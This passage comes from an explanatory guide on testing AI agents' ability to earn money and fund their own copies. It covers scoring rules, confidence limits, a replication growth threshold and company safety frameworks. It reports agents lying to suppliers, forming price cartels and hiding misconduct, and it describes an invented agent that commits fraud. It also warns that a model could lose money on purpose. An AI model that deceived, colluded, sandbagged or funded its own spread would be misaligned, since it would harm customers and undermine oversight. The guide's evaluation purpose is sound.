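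Every entry down to the announced profit is accurate, and no single correction would have wiped that profit out. The last correction is the least certain, because honest bargaining might have achieved some or all of the $240 the agent saved on its suppliers' first asking prices. The true figure therefore lies between a loss of $220 and a profit of $20. In a simulation, the tester can narrow this range by running the agent again with suppliers who check such bids.

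The effects of a cartel are harder to remove from the accounts, because it raises the profits of every member and sometimes of outsiders. If three agents agree to charge $3 for water, a fourth that refuses to join may sell more at $2.90 than it would have without the cartel. Subtracting only the proposer's gains would leave the other three agents with inflated scores. The organizer has to replay the game without the cartel or void it for everyone.

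### Whether prohibited earnings should count

The shop in the example made $170 or lost $220, depending on whether the tester counts the prohibited gains. People who want a ranking of business ability have good reason to leave them out. A real business that refuses refunds and breaks agreements loses customers and sometimes gets sued, and few simulators include either consequence. Counting the gains would also reward a developer for releasing a less honest model.

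One reason to count dishonest income is that deceiving a wary supplier takes planning and persuasion. Such income can also pay for a model's computers, so a test of how dangerous the model is should count it, along with the $500 gift, which brings the shop's earnings to $670.

There is also disagreement about what counts as misconduct in a simulation. Bluffing is accepted in poker, and an agent told that only its balance matters might reasonably treat bargaining the same way. Opus 4.8 reasoned similarly when it joined a cartel, noting that the simulation let agents discuss prices and that no rule forbade it. Fable 5 is harder to excuse because it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". An explicit rule in the instructions settles most of these cases. In a test of AI managers mentioned by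 TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested, though an agent may then behave better in the test than it would without the instruction.

Testers can exclude gains from misconduct only when they find the misconduct. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does. If so, excluding these gains would favor the agents that hide their misconduct best.

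Simply subtracting the gains also gives an agent nothing to lose by cheating. Suppose an act gains $200 and the tester detects one such act in four. If the tester only takes the $200 back, the agent still gains $150 on average. To remove the incentive, the tester would have to add a penalty of at least

gain × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection = $200 × 0.75 / 0.25 = $600

for each detected act. A score with penalties like these no longer measures earnings, however, and the tester can rarely estimate the chance of detection well. It is simpler to rank agents on profit without prohibited gains, disqualify those that break an explicit rule repeatedly, and print the unadjusted profit and the number of violations alongside. Readers who are worried about dangerous agents can then use the unadjusted column.

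## Deciding what a result says about danger

Suppose ten copies of an agent each try to earn a living for a month, and all ten lose money. That is enough to rank the agent near the bottom, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the agent could support itself without human help. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

### What a failed test rules out

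When ranking agents, the tester assumes that an agent has no skill until the results show otherwise, so the main error to avoid is mistaking luck for skill. A danger test instead starts from the assumption that the agent may be dangerous until the results show otherwise, and the main error is calling it safe because a small test found nothing.

AI companies have begun to accept this burden of proof, at least in writing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe, and says the argument may at first rest mainly on what the models can't do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

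According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. For example, on August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did have them.

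To find out what a series of failures rules out, suppose that an agent's true success rate is p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true success rate | Chance that an agent with a 10% success rate fails them all |
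|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 1% | Practically zero |

Each model in Make Me a Million-Bench failed five times out of five, so any one of them could still succeed up to 45% of the time under the same conditions. The limit is higher if the runs weren't independent, for example because they all took place in the same bad week.

A tester who measures profit in dollars can publish a similar limit beside the average:

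upper limit on average profit = average + t* × standard error

t* is about 1.7 for 30 runs and 2.1 for five. For Astra's five businesses, this gives −$89 + 2.1 × $43, just above zero before subtracting the computing bill.

That result is reassuring only if profits roughly follow a bell curve, as the formula assumes, and a few big winners can break that assumption. Suppose one business in ten makes $5,000 and the other nine lose $89 each. The average profit is $420, yet a sample of five contains no winner 59% of the time. If a test finds no winners, the tester should therefore add the possible income from successes that the test may have been too small to find. After 30 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If a success could plausibly bring in $5,000, the amount to add is 0.095 × $5,000 = $475 per run.

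### When an agent could pay for its own copies

The point at which an agent's expected income exceeds the cost of running it is a more useful threshold than Suleyman's target of $1 million, a round number at which nothing in particular happens. Above that point, the agent can keep itself running without further funding and spend the surplus on copies. At Bottleneck Labs' computing costs, each of the seven agents would have had to earn about $400 in three days to break even.

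Suppose each copy needs a stake S, to buy stock or place trades, and computing that costs C a month. At the end of the month it holds W. All of that money then pays for copies in the next month, including the original if it continues. The average number of copies that one copy funds is

R = average W / (S + C)

On average, one copy becomes Rᵗ copies after t months. With R = 1.2 there are about nine after a year, while with R = 0.8 almost none are left. The number of copies grows only if R is above 1, which means that W must exceed S + C on average. Subtracting S from both sides gives the threshold again, because W − S is the copy's income and C is the cost of running it. (Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for the people whom one patient infects.)

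Fair gambling can't meet this condition. Fair bets leave the average W equal to S, so R = S / (S + C), which is below 1. With a stake of $1,000 and $500 of computing, R is 0.67. One gambler in ten may turn $1,000 into $10,000, enough for more than six copies, but the other nine can't pay for any.

An agent with a real edge can meet the condition even if most of its copies fail. Suppose 15% of copies finish the month with $15,000 and the other 85% with nothing. A copy costs $1,500 a month, so each success funds ten more, and R = 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. A single copy's line will still probably die out. The copy either fails in its first month or leaves ten lines that must all die out, so the chance x of extinction satisfies x = 0.85 + 0.15x¹⁰, whose smaller solution is 91%. But if someone starts 50 copies, the chance that all their lines die out is below 1%.

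An average log growth score would rank this agent last because most of its runs end in ruin. That may be right for a ranking, whose readers might trust an agent with their only savings. A danger test has to use average earnings across all runs, even if many end in ruin. In the earlier betting example, staking 40% each time ruined the typical bettor. But if 1,000 copies of an agent bet that way on separate matches and share their money equally after each round, their total grows by about 4% a round with little variation, or roughly fiftyfold over 100 rounds.

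The growth condition depends on some strong assumptions.

- **Pooled funds.** Successful copies have to spend their gains on other copies. If each keeps its own money and goes on raising its stakes, most will end up like the typical bettor.
- **Independent outcomes.** If all copies make the same bet, they succeed or fail together. In the example with R = 1.5, the average number of copies would still grow, but there would be an 85% chance of losing them all in the first month.
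- **Enough customers.** If a line of business yields at most $60,000 a month in total and each copy costs $500 to run, it can support no more than 120 copies. Further growth requires another line of business.

Outside resistance also lowers R. If banks and hosting companies shut down a third of the copies each month and seize their money, an R of 1.5 falls to 1.

A copy also needs the model's weights. Kinniment and colleagues did not require an agent to steal its own weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if someone leaked them. If anyone can download a model's weights, the agent has no need to steal them.

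Simulated income can greatly overstate an agent's ability to fund itself. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol's $14,428 from a stake of $500 and $104 of computing would make R about 24 per year, yet newer models lost money in every real business they ran. Before concluding that an agent can fund itself, the tester has to know whether real customers would spend as freely as the simulated ones.

### How good a warning sign profit is

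A sustained, audited profit from real customers is strong evidence that an agent can support itself. The agent must have completed every step, including ones no tester thought of, so nobody has to guess whether it could combine its separate abilities. A low profit is much harder to interpret.

An agent may fail to earn because its competitors are better or because a bank refuses to open an account for it. Neither failure shows that the agent can't run a business. The competition may be weaker in another trade, and a human accomplice could supply the account.

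Profit also lags behind the abilities that produce it. If a business needs ten steps to go right and the agent manages each one 80% of the time, it completes all ten 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 60% of the time. An agent can therefore improve a good deal while still losing money, then become profitable quite suddenly. Cheaper computing can also make an agent profitable without any improvement in the agent. One that earns $230 a month and costs $500 to run would fund itself if the price of the same computing fell below $230.

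A low profit may also mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper limit on a model's risk, because someone else could fine-tune it, write better prompts or build tools that make websites easier for it to use. Andon Labs improved Opus 4.8's vending balance just by lowering its reasoning setting. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing them. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of such testing as a lower bound.

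People who misuse a model will search for the best prompt, so a danger tester should too, even though trying many prompts inflates the winner's score in a ranking. The tester still needs to score the best prompt on a fresh set of runs.

Finally, profit doesn't show whether a model would try to support itself if nobody asked it to. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability alone, so when a model refused a step, they edited its reply into a willing one and let it continue. In one phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Inclination matters for the overall risk, and Google considers it when deciding whether a model that could evade oversight is acceptable. Inclination can also spoil the test, because a model inclined to look harmless could lose money on purpose.

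Tests of component tasks are better at ruling out danger. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that were easier than replication, so an agent able to replicate should pass most or all of them. Consistent failure at an essential step is better evidence of safety than a month of losses. It is also practical to repeat such tests a hundred times. But passing them proves little, since an agent that can do each step may be unable to combine them.

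An agent's failure on a component task is reassuring only if nobody else can do that task for it. On the hardest versions of RepliBench's tasks, the best model passed the 50% mark on only nine of the 20 task families, but the AI Security Institute warned that human help might be enough to close the remaining gaps. It makes sense to start with the component tasks and pay for a full profit test once an agent passes the ones that accomplices can't easily do for it.

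### Earning money in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Early versions included self-funding among these abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction at the highest of four levels of autonomy, and gave completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr as an example of the "medium" level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a level for models that acquire resources by themselves and use them to sustain additional copies on rented hardware. The wording of that level is close to the growth condition.

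Self-funding is less prominent in later versions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the company's "research categories", which could pose severe risks but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Google's framework of April 2026 has capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, stealth and AI research, but none for earning money. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has none either, and its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

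The closest current match is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three tiers for loss of control that OpenAI calls exploratory. One example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while others actively try to stop it. The framework also counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it, so an agent that funds itself with stolen money would be a concern even if it never copied itself. OpenAI's rules may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework.

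A plausible reason for the shift is that a misaligned model inside an AI company wouldn't need to earn money, because it would already be running on the company's computers. Earning money matters more for models that anyone can download or that someone has stolen.

A tester who finds a self-funding agent can't look up which safeguards most companies would require, so the tester and the developer should agree before the test on what each verdict will lead to.

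They can also borrow Google's idea of an alert threshold, set low enough that a model shouldn't reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Suppose an agent costs $500 a month to run, the upper limit on its monthly income is $300, and each recent release has raised that limit by $100. The limit is still below $500, but two more releases could bring it there, so the next test should come before then.

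### One evaluation, two verdicts

Here is an invented evaluation of an agent that runs a small online shop. The team registers this plan before the test:

1. Each run lasts one simulated month, with a stake of $1,000 and about $500 of computing. The team draws new customers and suppliers for every run, and sets the simulator so that a simple script earns about as much as comparable real shops do.
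2. The team tries 20 prompts in a pilot, chooses the best one and starts 30 new runs with it. Only these runs count, and nobody looks at the results until all 30 have finished.
3. For the ranking, the team removes prohibited gains and subtracts what the script earned in the same simulated world. The agent has shown skill if t is above 2.05.
4. For the danger test, all income counts. If the upper 95% limit on average income is below $500, the team rules out self-funding in these conditions. If the lower limit is above $500, self-funding is shown. Anything in between is "not ruled out", and the developer must apply the same safeguards as if it had been shown.
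5. If any run makes a large profit, the team gives that run's notes to 30 new copies.

The agent loses $400 in 24 runs, gains $1,500 in five and gains $9,000 in one, all before the computing bill. The log shows that in the $9,000 run, the agent took payment for goods it never sent. Without that money, the run would have lost $400 like most of the others.

| | For the ranking | For the danger test |
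|---|---|---|
| What counts | Permitted profit minus the script's profit | All income before computing |
| Average per run | −$133 | $230 |
| Standard error | $140 | $330 |
| Result | t = −0.95 | 95% limits of −$330 and $790 |
| Verdict | No evidence of skill | Self-funding not ruled out |

Both verdicts are correct. The agent did slightly worse than a script that makes no decisions, so nobody should rank it as a good shopkeeper. The best estimate of R is 1,230 / 1,500 = 0.82, which is too low for growth, but the upper limit of 1.19 is high enough.

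If anything, the limit of $790 is too low, because the average depends so much on one run. One success in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and at that rate the average income would be about $1,300. However, the simulator may overstate income, since some real customers would have got their money back from their card companies.

A smaller test could easily have looked more reassuring. If the team had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only losses.

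Settling the matter with more runs of the same kind would be expensive. If the true average is $230, the team would need about 280 runs for an 80% chance of bringing the upper limit below $500, and the 250 extra runs would cost $125,000 in computing. The planned follow-up costs $15,000 and would address a more important question, because copies of an agent can share what they learn. A method that only one copy in 30 discovers may soon be available to all of them.

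Suppose 12 of the 30 copies that receive the notes also make $9,000, and the rest lose $400. Their average income is $3,360, with a lower limit of about $1,900. These results now show self-funding, at least for customers as trusting as the simulated ones, and the best estimate of R is 2.9. The agent's place in the ranking doesn't change, because all the new income came from fraud.
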